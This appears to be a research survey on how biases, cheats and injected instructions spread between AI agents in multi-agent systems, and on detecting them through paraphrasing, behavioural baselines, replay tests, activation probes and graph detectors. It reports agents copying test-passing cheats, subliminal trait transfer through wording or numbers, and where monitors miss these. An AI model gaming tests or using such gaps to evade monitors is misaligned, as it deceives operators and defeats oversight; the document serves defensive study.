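A paraphraser is itself a language model, and every message passes through it. If an attacker compromised it, or if it had a bias of its own, it would have the same reach as an agent at the centre of a star network.

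### Faithful paraphrases from a biased model

The closest direct evidence on whether wording alone can pass on a trait comes from a training experiment. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) gave GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt about loving an animal and asked it to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes and envelopes. They then trained a second copy of the model on 10,000 of the paraphrases and asked it for its favourite animal. For comparison, they trained a third copy on paraphrases by a model without that prompt.

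Their filtering was stricter than most operators would tolerate:

- A judge scored how faithfully each paraphrase kept the original meaning, from 0 to 1, and they discarded anything that scored 0.95 or less.
- A keyword filter removed words associated with the animal. For eagles, the list included "majestic", "cliff" and even "sharp".
- They removed refusals, comments about the task and stray characters.
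- A second judge rescored samples for the two animals with the strongest results. On the unrelated sentences, it rejected only about 2% of what the first had accepted.

Even so, the trained models named dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than the comparison models did, and eagles 11.1 points more often. The increases were much smaller for the other three animals, at 2.6 points for elephants, 2.1 for wolves and 3.6 for owls, and the increase for owls could have been chance.

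Gisler and colleagues then had the dolphin-loving model paraphrase sentences that insulted dolphins. Training on the paraphrases increased the preference for dolphins by 18.1 points, almost as much as before, and the equivalent increase for eagles was 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by the neutral model caused no significant rise, so frequent mention of the animals doesn't explain the effect. The second judge and a manual check found a few paraphrases that softened or reversed the insult, at most 0.3% of the accepted samples they checked.

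The researchers have several doubts about their result. Only two of the five preferences transferred strongly, and the experiment used one model and tested no trait that matters for safety. No humans checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, and both judges may have missed small differences in meaning. The researchers also did not investigate how the preference was encoded.

In Gisler and colleagues' word counts, "countless" appeared 24 times in the eagle-loving model's paraphrases and once in the neutral model's. No single sentence containing that word would look suspicious, but comparing thousands of messages might reveal a change in the sender. The counts are hard to interpret because each original sentence had several paraphrases, so one choice of word could appear many times, and the researchers did no statistical tests on them. An operator would also need a large sample of the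 same agent's writing from before the attack.

This experiment shows that content filters can fail, but it didn't test paraphrasing as a defence, because the biased model wrote the paraphrases itself. A defender would have an unbiased model rewrite the biased agent's messages. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested that approach, also in training. Hidden preferences for a country, a religion or a politician persisted after a different model had reworded every sample. None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped the transfer, even when a judge was given the exact details of the attack and the preference it was meant to spread.

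Draganov and colleagues also found that the preference passed much less readily when models were trained on answers to narrower questions. In one comparison, models trained on answers to very open-ended questions named the target more than half the time, while those trained on answers to moderately open-ended questions did so less than 20% of the time. This is some indirect evidence for restricting message formats, since that also leaves the sender fewer choices.

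### Why transfer is also fragile

Other work suggests that the effect is fragile. According to Gisler and colleagues, Schrodi and colleagues found that less of a trait passed to the student when its task prompt reworded the teacher's. Morgulis and Hewitt found that prompting a teacher to love an animal produced meaningful transfer in only one of the four models they tested.

These findings are compatible with the paraphrase experiment. Schrodi and colleagues changed the request and saw transfer weaken, while Gisler and colleagues deliberately gave teacher and student the same instructions and controlled the meaning of the reply. A trait may therefore survive strict checks on content and still depend on the context around it. Divergence tokens might explain part of this, since a different request could change where a biased teacher's choices stand out, but nobody has tested this for paraphrases.

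Agents in a real team rarely share a context. A security reviewer and a test writer have different instructions and files, whereas the five untouched agents in the lion experiment all had the same system prompt. The effect could therefore be weaker in practice. Draganov's experiments found strong transfer and Schrodi's team found that transfer was fragile, but both results are about training, so we can't use them to determine what a single message does.

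Another reason for caution is the difference in the amount of data. The student models in these experiments trained on thousands of samples, which can add up to a strong signal even if each contributes almost nothing. An agent may read only a few messages from a compromised agent. A paraphraser that leaves a faint trace in each message could therefore fail to protect a training set but still protect a team of agents well enough.

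### When the reviewer is right but too late

A copied cheat is visible in the message, and checks are good at finding it. Vaid's AI reviewer rejected nearly all copied cheats, yet many agents that saw the rejected code still cheated. Even a conventional program can recognise many cheats. Vaid used one to measure his results, and after it was revised, at least 99.4% of its flags were correct in the six experiments that followed. That figure doesn't measure how many cheats the program missed, but recognising cheats is clearly not the main difficulty.

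In the formula, f(m) is correct, but it decides only whether the system accepts the code. The next agent can still read the code after the verdict, and H(m, r) depends on whether it does.

Adding a disclaimer did little to change this. When the record was labeled as for information only, 80% of gpt-4.1 agents copied the cheat, compared with 86% without the label. Hiding who wrote the code might not be enough either. Among agents working alone, 12 of 60 cheated after seeing a working cheat with no author's name, compared with 4 of 60 that saw no cheat. Attributing the cheat to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference.

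A filter for cheats would therefore have to hold each submission until the reviewer approves it. Teammates would have to wait, and the reviewer would need to tell cheats from honest failures. The automatic labels in most of Vaid's experiments couldn't distinguish the two, because they marked everything that failed the tests as rejected. Deleting rejected work from such a record would also remove honest attempts that might have shown teammates where the fault was.

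Holding messages back for review also makes the occasional mistake more serious, because any cheat the reviewer misses appears in the record as accepted work. Vaid's reviewer missed 1 cheat in 172, and one accepted cheat can be enough to start the copying. An operator would therefore still need a way to withdraw a submission later. Even then, agents that had already read the submission would keep it in their context until someone restarted them or deleted it from there.

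Watching what agents write afterwards is a poor substitute. In the experiments in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), 332 of 420 agents read a message from a cheating teammate. Members of only 9 of the 140 teams then posted anything, and no agent expressed agreement in the chat. Anyone reading the chat would have seen the original message but almost nothing of how the others responded to it. The message had some influence, since a few agents cited the team's supposed norm elsewhere to justify what they did, but its effect on behaviour was modest. Without monitoring, 70.0% of agents cheated when the cheating teammate posted a message, compared with 64.3% when that teammate stayed silent. With monitoring, the gap was only one percentage point.

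### The routes compared

The table separates two forms of the fourth route, because a number and a choice of phrasing call for different defences.

| Route | What a reader can see | Check that could catch it | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | The order itself | Trained classifier or judge | Liu's best classifier caught 82% to 100% of injections in simulated tool outputs |
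| Persuasion | The cause, and usually a request to pass it on | Classifier or judge that looks for such requests | A classifier caught every infected memory in the main test of *Share-Borne AI Virus* |
| Example | The cheat, as working code | Reviewer that holds code back until it passes | Vaid's reviewer rejected nearly every cheat but left it readable |
| Unrelated content, such as a number | The number, with no link to the trait | Counts of repetition, removal of off-task content, a restricted format | Weckbecker and colleagues tested no defence |
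| Choice of wording | Ordinary text | Paraphrasing, spelling correction | Boix-Adsera and Tessler reworded only the text around their cues |

A researcher could fill the gap in the fourth row fairly cheaply, because the chain experiment used small, freely available models. They could repeat it with a classifier, a judge or a paraphraser between each pair of agents, and compare the chosen numbers with random ones as before. The test would be more useful if it also included the invoice case, with each number mentioned only once. If the effect disappeared, an attacker would have to rely on repetition, which an operator can count, but if it remained, a filter would have nothing conspicuous to detect.

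## Testing the behaviour of agents that receive messages

An operator can test the agent that receives messages, rather than the messages themselves, by asking it the same questions before and after it reads them. The method is the same whether the messages contain an order, an argument, an example of another agent cheating or an invoice number. However, detecting small changes takes a very large number of questions, and someone has to decide what to ask about.

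### Baselines

The operator first asks the agent a fixed set of questions and records how often it gives a worrying answer. At intervals, software copies the agent, asks the copy the same questions, deletes the copy and compares the new rate with the old one. It raises an alarm if the difference exceeds a set threshold. Questioning a copy keeps the test out of the live agent's context, where a few hundred questions about lying and seizing power could easily affect its work.

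The copy needs everything the live agent has in its context. In Vaid's experiments, the habit of cheating largely disappeared when a fresh agent inherited only notes, so a tester who questioned a copy with a summarised context could approve an agent that was about to cheat. The copy also needs the team's shared record, in case it contains a cheat that the team has accepted.

To set the threshold, the operator needs to know how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured this by putting every question to the same model twice and comparing the answers. One set tested whether the model would decline power or resources it didn't need. Across 40 model set-ups, the rate at which the model declined typically differed by about 3 percentage points between the two runs, so a threshold of 2 points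 would cause false alarms much of the time. The same model also gave readings up to about 3 points apart on different servers, which is a good reason to run the baseline and later tests on the same one.

A fresh agent makes a poor baseline because a day of ordinary work changes an agent's context, which may change its answers for harmless reasons. Copies that have read comparable messages from trusted colleagues would be a fairer comparison. Similarly, Kaplan compared models trained on bad medical advice with models trained on good advice about the same questions, because training on good advice can itself make a model refuse fewer harmful requests.

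In the same experiments, one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, was trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned before answering, it answered almost exactly like the model trained on good advice. With reasoning switched off, it gave the acceptable answer about power and resources 30 points less often. A tester should therefore question the copy with reasoning on and off, although it isn't known whether reasoning also hides changes that come from messages.

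Kaplan did test one change made by text alone, which is closer to what happens between agents. An untrained Qwen model read 100 earlier exchanges, written as though it had given the harmful medical advice itself. Its answers about power and resources moved by less than 1 point, and it gave no harmful medical advice. But on 55 of 790 attempts, it ran out of tokens while reasoning and gave no answer, which never happened after it read good advice. A monitor that discarded unanswered questions would have missed the clearest sign that the text had affected the model.

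### Replaying a message

A baseline test can show that an agent has changed, but not which message changed it. To test whether a particular message did, the operator can restore a copy of the agent to its state just before it read the message, then run it repeatedly with the message and with a neutral substitute. If everything else stays the same, a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the message.

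Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, ran tests of this kind on records that agents retrieve from long-term memory. They had a language model remove anything that looked harmful from one record at a time, then ran the agent to the end of the task with the original record and with the edited one. They checked whether the agent's next action changed and whether the edited record stopped an attack, prevented a violation or rescued a failed task. Agents don't behave identically every time, so the researchers ran each comparison three times and took the majority result. Testing four records this way requires about 15 runs for every action the agent takes, which is far too slow to do while an agent is working.

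In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) replayed only one step at a time. Whenever an agent proposes a tool call, their system reruns that step with a version of the outside text that keeps the facts but weakens anything that directs the agent. If the agent no longer proposes the call, the system blocks it. The rerun keeps the original history because separate runs soon diverge for harmless reasons. The system stopped every standard attack on four models, but it used about twice as many tokens and reduced the agents' performance on legitimate tasks by around 3%. Attackers who knew the defence and could keep refining their text succeeded 6.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5.

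*AgentSentry* (2026) also masks the user's request. It runs the agent four times, once for each combination of original or masked request and original or cleaned outside text. If the agent still takes an action when the request is masked, but not when the outside text is cleaned, the outside text is probably causing the action.

All three designs depend on what the system removes from the text. A language model that strips out suspicious instructions would leave an invoice number unchanged, so both runs would contain the same number and the test would find no effect. The test by He and colleagues also excludes attacks that change only what an agent writes, such as a biased review, so it would not cover a new fondness for lions even if the number were removed.

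To detect a biased number, the replay must replace it with a random one and keep the rest of the message unchanged. Deleting the whole message would bring back the problem that Weckbecker and colleagues used random numbers to avoid.

A tester needs to compare the original number with several random substitutes, because random numbers also differ in their effects. With 10 substitutes, a harmless original has a 1 in 11 chance of producing the largest shift in behaviour. With 19, the chance falls to 1 in 20. An agent that looks up a made-up invoice number will get an error and change its behaviour for that reason, so the tester would also have to supply a matching record for every substitute.

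### How many answers it takes

Suppose that an agent answers correctly with probability p₁ before a message and p₂ after it. The number of independent answers a tester needs in each condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting changes in either direction, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many answers.

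At the end of Weckbecker and colleagues' shorter chain, the gap in truthfulness between the two kinds of number was 0.4 points, from 74.2% to 73.8%. To detect it, a tester would need

n = 7.85 × (0.1914 + 0.1934) / 0.004² ≈ 190,000

answers in each condition. In the games run by Chang and colleagues, by contrast, Llama's score for Machiavellianism rose by 36 points after it met a malicious player. Even in the least favourable case, with both rates near 50%, that takes only

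n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.36² ≈ 30

Detecting a 5-point change near 50% takes about 1,600 trials. Behavioural tests are therefore practical for the hostility in those games but not, in this simple form, for the truthfulness effect in the chain.

The 190,000 answers also have to be independent. The version of TruthfulQA in the chain experiment has 684 questions, so a tester would have to ask each one about 280 times, and would still learn only how the agent does on those 684. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of error, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of questions. Repeating the questions averages out only the first. Rewording them helps less than it seems to, because answers to different wordings of the same question tend to agree. Kaplan used six wordings of most questions, and the agreement among the answers multiplied the variance of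 a comparison by up to three.

### Getting more from each question

Asking the same questions before and after is much more efficient than asking different ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question, which has variance

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The last term is large when the two conditions agree on most questions, as they should when one agent has merely read one more message. Suppose the message turns 1.2% of answers from right to wrong and 0.8% from wrong to right. Accuracy still falls by 0.4 points, but only the 2% of answers that changed add to the noise, so the tester needs about

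n = 7.85 × 0.02 / 0.004² ≈ 9,800

questions, roughly a twentieth as many as before. The 2% is an invented figure, and the saving shrinks if many answers change at random.

Reading the probability of each answer, instead of sampling one answer, removes the randomness of sampling. In an example from Miller where the questions' difficulty is evenly spread, this cuts the variance by two thirds. It works only when the agent answers immediately, without reasoning, which is also the condition in which Kaplan's changes were easiest to see. Making the model always pick its most likely answer can increase the variance, as Miller shows, and tests the agent in a setting it may never work in, so it is not a substitute.

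By Wang's figures, two models typically have to differ by 11 points on a coding test of 164 questions for the gap to be significant. Pairing the questions or averaging repeated answers alone reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

An operator with many similar agents can also pool their answers. If 20 agents have all shifted by the same small amount, each has to answer only a twentieth of the questions. But pooling can hide a large change in a single agent. If one agent in 20 moves by 36 points, the average moves by only 1.8, and detecting that takes about 12,000 answers in each condition. Testing the 20 agents separately takes about 600 in total, though allowing for false alarms would raise that number.

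### Many tests, many false alarms

If a tester checks 12 traits at the 5% significance level and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 46%. Hourly tests of 20 agents on those traits would produce about 290 false alarms a day.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. Chang and colleagues did this for 12 traits and four models, which left about 0.1% for each test. Large changes still take relatively few answers to detect. Even if the operator divides the 5% among all 5,760 of that day's tests, detecting a 36-point change takes about 110 answers instead of 30. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, also offers a more lenient procedure by Benjamini and Hochberg, which limits the expected share of alarms that are false rather than the chance of any false alarm.

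A monitor that runs indefinitely can't divide its allowed false-alarm rate by the number of tests, because that number isn't fixed. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, adapted a betting method to solve this. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, for each batch of answers, bets that the old and new behaviour differ. If nothing has changed, no strategy can increase the stake on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore check after every batch and raise the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

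In their main experiment, Richter and colleagues retrained models to remove their safety training and scored the toxicity of their answers. The test detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 answers, with a false alarm rate below 5%. The tester can also set a tolerance for small differences, which would suit agents because their context keeps changing. However, the experiments covered only altered models, not agents that had received messages.

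### Questions, tasks and notes

Questionnaires can easily supply thousands of answers, but they measure what an agent says about itself, and the agent may still be playing a part when it answers. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried questioning their coding agents after each session but gave up, because some models responded as if surprised to get a question instead of the next step of their work, and their answers couldn't show whether they had adopted the idea.

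The researchers also had a language model judge the transcripts, but its judgments were very noisy because agents sometimes played along with an idea in their messages without properly adopting it. The researchers settled on the memory file, which agents use partly as a private scratchpad. In their experiments with pairs of agents, however, they used questions to track how beliefs faded, so how a tester delivers a question may matter more than asking itself. A question disguised as a normal request from a colleague might work better.

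Checking memory files can also miss a compromised agent, because an agent that writes nothing looks healthy. These checks would be nearly useless against a bias that spreads through unrelated words, because an agent that has become fonder of lions, for example, has no reason to record it.

Giving the copy a real task comes closest to measuring what the operator cares about. Vaid's second programming problem was such a task. The difference in cheating rates, 70% against 32%, is large enough to detect with about 23 agents in each condition, but each agent has to work through a whole problem. When only notes were passed on, the difference shrank to 39% against 32%, which would take about 730 agents in each condition to detect. An operator could use questionnaires for frequent checks and save tasks for agents that look suspicious, as long as the questionnaire measures something that also affects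 the agent's work.

### Detectors that watch agents at work

Some detectors monitor the agent's normal activity without asking it questions. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) includes several that ignore content. One counts how often the agent uses each tool, and another uses features such as the number of steps and the share of actions that write or change something. Such a detector might pick up odd behaviour regardless of its cause. However, the tool counter outputs only zeros for an agent whose tools were all missing from the counter's training data.

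*SafetyDrift* (2026) compares monitors that try to catch agents before they break a safety rule. A keyword monitor caught 44.7% of violations, often too late, because it reacted only when the agent used a dangerous tool. A Markov monitor, which uses the agent's current state to estimate what is likely to happen next, did much better. Pan and colleagues instead trained a small model to predict the results of their replay tests, so that a working agent wouldn't have to run them.

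| Detector | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *SafetyDrift*, language model judging one step | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| *SafetyDrift*, language model judging with three steps of context | 57.9% | 47.1% |
| *SafetyDrift*, Markov monitor | over 90% | under 15% |
| Pan and colleagues, best general-purpose model | 33% to 56% | 10% |
| Pan and colleagues, trained model | 48% to 73% | 10% |

The two studies used different tasks, so only rows from the same study can be compared. The *SafetyDrift* test was also small, and the 95% interval for its one-step judge runs from 37% to 68%.

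As with the message classifiers, most alarms are false when harm is rare. In one of Pan and colleagues' tests, about 4% of the retrieved records made the agent's behaviour worse. The trained model caught 55% of these, but about four in five of the records it flagged were harmless. The model also did much worse without the agent's recent history, which fits the idea that a message's effect depends on the state of the agent that reads it.

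*Agent Drift* (2026) proposes a single stability index for a whole multi-agent system. The paper's figures all come from simulations, so they can't show how often the index would detect a change in real agents.

### Not knowing which trait to test

Weckbecker and colleagues found the preference for lions because they had chosen lions in advance. An operator checking the same agents for hostility would have had no reason to ask about animals, and could have concluded that the messages had no effect.

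A broader set of questions helps up to a point. The public collection that Chang and colleagues used covers more than 100 traits, with 1,000 questions for each. If a tester asked 100,000 of those questions before and after, without pairing them, and divided the 5% false-positive rate among 100 traits, the smallest change the test could reliably detect would be about 10 points on any one trait. That would catch a large shift, but only in a trait the collection covers. The tester would also have to report each trait separately. In a preliminary trial covering seven kinds of misalignment, Kaplan found clear shifts in two but no change in the overall score.

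Broad tests can still miss a change that appears only in rare circumstances. Richter and colleagues say their method isn't designed for highly isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that needs a particular trigger.

Another approach is to test whether a model has changed at all. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent models the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first token of the reply. The method detected a single step of further training in some models, and hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year. It scored 0.915 at telling altered models from originals, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

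An agent's probabilities change whenever it reads something new, so this test alone would raise an alarm after almost every message. It might work better as part of a replay test. If one invoice number moved the probabilities much further than 19 random numbers did, it would be worth investigating even if nobody knew what it did. The idea is untested, and a number could well shift a preference for lions without affecting the reply to "x".

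The agent may also realise that it is being tested. Two language models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. The Qwen model's reasoning normally mentioned being tested on 11% to 15% of questions, but this rose to 75% after it read the 100 harmful exchanges. Its answers drifted at least as much on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, so there was no sign that awareness of being tested distorted the results, though Kaplan couldn't rule it out.

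Replaying the agent's real work avoids some of these problems, because the work doesn't look like a test and nobody has to decide which trait to look for. The operator reruns the work with the original message and with each substitute, then compares what the agent does next. But useful messages are supposed to change what an agent does. It is fairly clear which changes are legitimate when the message is an invoice number, since the number should determine which record the agent opens but not whether it reports a problem it finds there. For a colleague's argument or a piece of code, someone still has to decide.

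## Reading internal states and tracing influence between agents

Behavioural tests measure what an agent writes or does. An operator who runs the model on their own computers can also read its activations, and may find a change there before the agent acts on it. Neither method shows where the change came from. To find out, the operator has to trace messages and files back through the network.

### How a probe works

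A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on many prompts that have the property and many that don't, and saves the activations h from one layer each time. In the simplest design, the probe is the difference between the two averages:

d = average h with the property − average h without it

For a new input, the researcher multiplies h and d entry by entry and adds up the products. A higher total means the activations lie further in the direction of the property.

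Vaid built a probe of this kind at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B to detect a statement that cheating on the tests was permitted. He trained it on different problems from the ones in his experiment, so it couldn't succeed by recognising them. On his scale, 0 is the reading for a model working alone and 1 is for a model whose prompt permits cheating. When the model could see an accepted cheat, the reading was 0.49, and when it saw the same cheat without labels, the reading was 0.35.

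This fits his idea that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, but it is weak evidence. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0.36 to 0.61 and from 0.22 to 0.47. If the label made no difference and the two averages are independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in eight. About 70% of the rise occurred even without a label. Seeing a colleague cheat may be enough to suggest permission, or the probe may respond to any text about getting round tests.

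A reading also doesn't show that this direction affects whether the model cheats. Testing that would require changing the activations along that direction and seeing whether copying changed, as Blank and colleagues did with their steering vectors.

A probe used for monitoring may also detect only what an agent has read, which the operator could learn from a log. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by comparing agents that have all faced the same pressure to join in breaking a rule. The probe has to separate those that will give in from those that won't, before they write anything. The paper also cites earlier work in which monitors that read text often matched monitors that read internal states at forecasting unauthorised actions.

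Probes for deception can miss models that justify their hostility. For *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) trained two models that behaved with almost identical hostility, but one had learned to justify its hostility as protective. Probes caught the plainly hostile model more than 95% of the time and the self-justifying one almost never. They might also miss an agent that another agent has persuaded to join a seemingly good cause, although Haralambiev's models acquired their attitudes in training.

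### Looking for anything unusual

A probe needs a property to look for, which brings back the problem of guessing the trait in advance. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, built a detector called AcMAS that needs only examples of normal work. It takes the activations at the model's last layer as an agent finishes a response and scales them to length 1. The average over normal responses, μ, serves as the reference, and each new response gets the score

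δ = 1 − (h / |h|) · μ

An agent counts as suspicious if δ is above 0.12. About 50 normal examples were enough for a good reference, and the readings added about 0.2% to the running time.

In the main tests, the researchers compromised agents with ordinary-looking prompts, tool results and memories that contained false information. AcMAS reached an F1 score of 0.92 to 0.95, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of compromised agents that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. AcMAS wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of normal readings, or about one false alarm per round in a team of 20 agents.

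Xu and colleagues did not test a bias carried by unrelated words. An agent gushing about a number would probably look unusual beside agents that write code, whether the number carried a bias or was random. If the number appeared once in an invoice, its effect could easily be smaller than the normal variation between tasks.

The choice of layer also matters. In one test, AcMAS scored 0.95 at the last layer, 0.86 at middle layers and 0.71 at early ones. When Velmurugan swapped states in Llama 3.1 8B, the number had almost no influence at the answer position even halfway through the model. Vaid's probe reads the same model about a third of the way through. A probe at that depth might work well for permission and still detect none of a number's effect on an answer about animals.

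### Where the trait sits in the model

The location of a trait also determines which audits work after training. Madl compared three cases in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*.

In a small image-recognition network, a check made before training predicted almost perfectly whether the student would pick up the teacher's ability. The check measures whether the student's first training step points in the direction the teacher's weights moved. The theorem by Cloud and colleagues relies on this alignment.

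In language models, students picked up a preference for a single word through other words with similar output vectors, even when Madl removed the word itself from the training signal. Separately trained models develop similar overlaps between vectors, so the preference also passed between them, and the early check was no longer reliable. But the finished student was easy to audit. Madl searched the whole vocabulary for words that the student was unusually likely to produce compared with students trained without the trait. The preferred word was among the top five for all 32 students in both model families.

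Sycophancy, here a tendency to agree with false claims, was much harder to find. Madl removed the words that express agreement or correction from the training signal, but the students still acquired 63% of the teacher's tendency. The students' sycophancy depended mainly on the layers before the output. The vocabulary search detected a change, but editing the words it flagged left the sycophancy intact. Four kinds of audit failed on sycophancy in two model families.

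This is discouraging for operators, because dishonesty and a readiness to cheat are probably more like sycophancy than a fondness for one word. Madl studied only training, but the vocabulary search could be adapted to messages. An operator would compare the probability of every possible next word after the original message and after several neutral substitutes, and so would not need to know in advance to look for a word such as "lion". How well this would work is unknown.

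### Reading a trait from the weights

In November 2026, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, introduced a method called the weight lens, which identifies a trait from a trained model's weights. They trained copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on number lists from teachers that loved an animal or a colour. For each candidate word w, they found the direction τ that represents the word in the original model, then measured how much of the change in weights pointed that way:

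s(w) = Σₘ |τᵀΔWₘ|²

Here ΔWₘ is the change that training made to weight matrix m. Among 12,688 English words, the lens ranked the trait first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. When another word came first, it was closely related to the trait, such as "kitten" for students that loved cats. Among 30 possible answers, the lens ranked the trait first for 25 students, while ranking the answers by the probability each student gave them did so for at most 17.

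If an agent has only read messages, every ΔW is zero and every word scores zero, so the lens can't detect a bias that exists only in context. It could still help an operator who trains new models on transcripts of agents' work.

One comparison method that Amjith and colleagues tried might apply to context. They compared the average change in the student's activations, instead of its weights, with the same word directions. General words such as "awesome" ranked highest until they used students with other traits as a reference. The trait then ranked in the top ten for 26 of 30 students. A prompt about cats also acts much like a fixed shift in activations. An operator could therefore measure the shift that a message causes, use messages with random numbers as the reference, and rank the words. A researcher could try this on the agents in the chain experiment.

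An operator who rents a closed model over the internet can do none of this, because they receive only text, sometimes with a few token probabilities. Vaid had to switch from a closed OpenAI model to a much smaller open one for his probe. Xu and colleagues point out that many companies keep privacy-sensitive work on local open models, which they could monitor. A provider could run probes for its customers, but it would need their help to learn what normal work looks like and which agents talk to one another.

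### Detectors that map the network

Graph-based detectors need only the messages, so they also work with closed models. They rely on embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings.

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) represents a network of agents as a graph. Each node holds an embedding of what one agent has written so far, and each edge holds embeddings of the messages sent between two agents. A graph neural network trained on labelled examples of attacks combines each agent's embedding with those of the agents that write to it, then estimates the probability that the agent is compromised or has absorbed the attack. After each round, the system cuts the outgoing links of flagged agents, so they can still read messages but can't send them.

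The defence worked well on the attacks it was trained on. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents, the success rate of one prompt-injection attack rose from 29% to 46% over three rounds without the defence, but was 28% with it. For an attack through tools, the rate rose from 3% to 37% without the defence and stayed at 3% with it.

Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, removed the need for examples of attacks. They trained a detector on normal conversations and imitated attacks by adding random noise to some of the embeddings. The detector represents each agent i by numbers zᵢ that combine its own message, its neighbours' messages and the group average. The agent's score is

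s(i) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

where sim measures similarity and N is the number of agents. An agent that resembles the others least gets the highest score, and the system cuts its links.

On a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, BlindGuard scored 60 to 94, while G-Safeguard, which trained on labelled attacks, scored 94 to 100. On a kind of attack it had not trained on, G-Safeguard scored only 60 to 64, while BlindGuard scored 73 to 79. But the researchers set BlindGuard to flag three agents every time, which was the number they had compromised. An operator wouldn't know that number, and in a healthy network the same rule would still cut off three agents.

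Xu and colleagues used their stealthier attacks to compare both systems with AcMAS. They also tested agents that worked at their own pace, as agents in many real systems do, instead of in rounds. The table gives the range of F1 scores.

| Detector | Agents working in rounds | Agents working at their own pace |
|---|---|---|
| AcMAS | 0.93 to 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| G-Safeguard | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.41 to 0.46 |
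| BlindGuard | 0.54 to 0.58 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

### Whether a map escapes the weakness of filters

These detectors use a graph of who wrote to whom, but they still represent each message by its meaning. So, like a content filter, they would barely distinguish two invoices that differ only in their reference number. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) found that when harmful messages resembled ordinary ones, the embeddings' score for separating attackers from other agents fell from 0.94 to 0.60 in the first round, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

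Their alternative uses the model's confidence in its own words, calculated from token probabilities. It separated the agents better, scoring 0.83 in the first round, but its score fell to 0.55 by the third if nobody blocked the suspicious messages. It seems unlikely to help with an invoice, because copying a reference number should not lower the agent's confidence.

Scoring agents by how much they differ from the group can also flag the wrong agents once a trait has spread. In a team where most agents have copied a cheat, as in Vaid's experiments, an honest agent would stand out, and a detector that could distinguish cheating code from honest code would cut off the honest agent. AcMAS became less reliable when more than half the agents were compromised. Comparing agents with a reference recorded before the trait spread would be safer than comparing them with each other.

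The table shows how close each method's experiments came to a bias that spreads between agents through unrelated words.

| Method | What the experiments covered | Tested on subliminal effects? |
|---|---|---|
| Vaid's probe | A visible cheat in a prompt | No |
| AcMAS | False information from prompts, tools and memories | No |
| Madl's vocabulary search | Preferences for single words | Yes, but only after training |
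| Weight lens | Traits learned from number lists | Yes, but only after training |
| G-Safeguard and BlindGuard | Prompt injection, tool attacks and poisoned memories | No |

### Recording what each agent read

A provenance record lists which messages and files each agent read, when it read them and what it wrote afterwards. It has to identify the exact version of each file, because agents overwrite files. If the operator also saves copies of the agents and tests them regularly, the record can help the operator find the source of a change in an agent, even if nobody recognises the harmful content.

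*MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting anomalies in multi-agent systems, cites tools such as AgentTrace and AgenTracer, which trace failures in these systems to their causes. A trait may be harder to trace than a failure, since an agent can acquire one without failing at any task.

In a hypothetical example of how a trace might work, an operator tests four agents every hour to see whether they report failed work honestly.

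| Time | Entry in the record |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | All four agents pass |
| 09:10 | The intake agent reads an outside email and writes summary A |
| 09:25 | The planner reads A and writes plan B |
| 09:40 | The coder reads B and an old bug report, C, then writes code D |
| 10:00 | The intake agent and the coder fail; the planner and the reporter pass |
| 10:15 | The reporter reads D |
| 11:00 | The reporter fails |

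The operator starts with the reporter. It changed after 10:00 and had read only D since then, so the operator traces D to the coder. The coder had read B and C since it last passed, so the operator replays its work many times, replacing one document at a time with a neutral version. Only replacing B prevents the change.

The planner, which wrote B, still passes. It runs on a different model, and the reference number it copied from A doesn't affect it. A search that followed only changed agents would stop here and wrongly blame the planner. When the operator changes the number in A and reruns the planner and then the coder, the coder stays honest. The intake agent wrote A and had read only the email since 09:00, so the email is the likely source.

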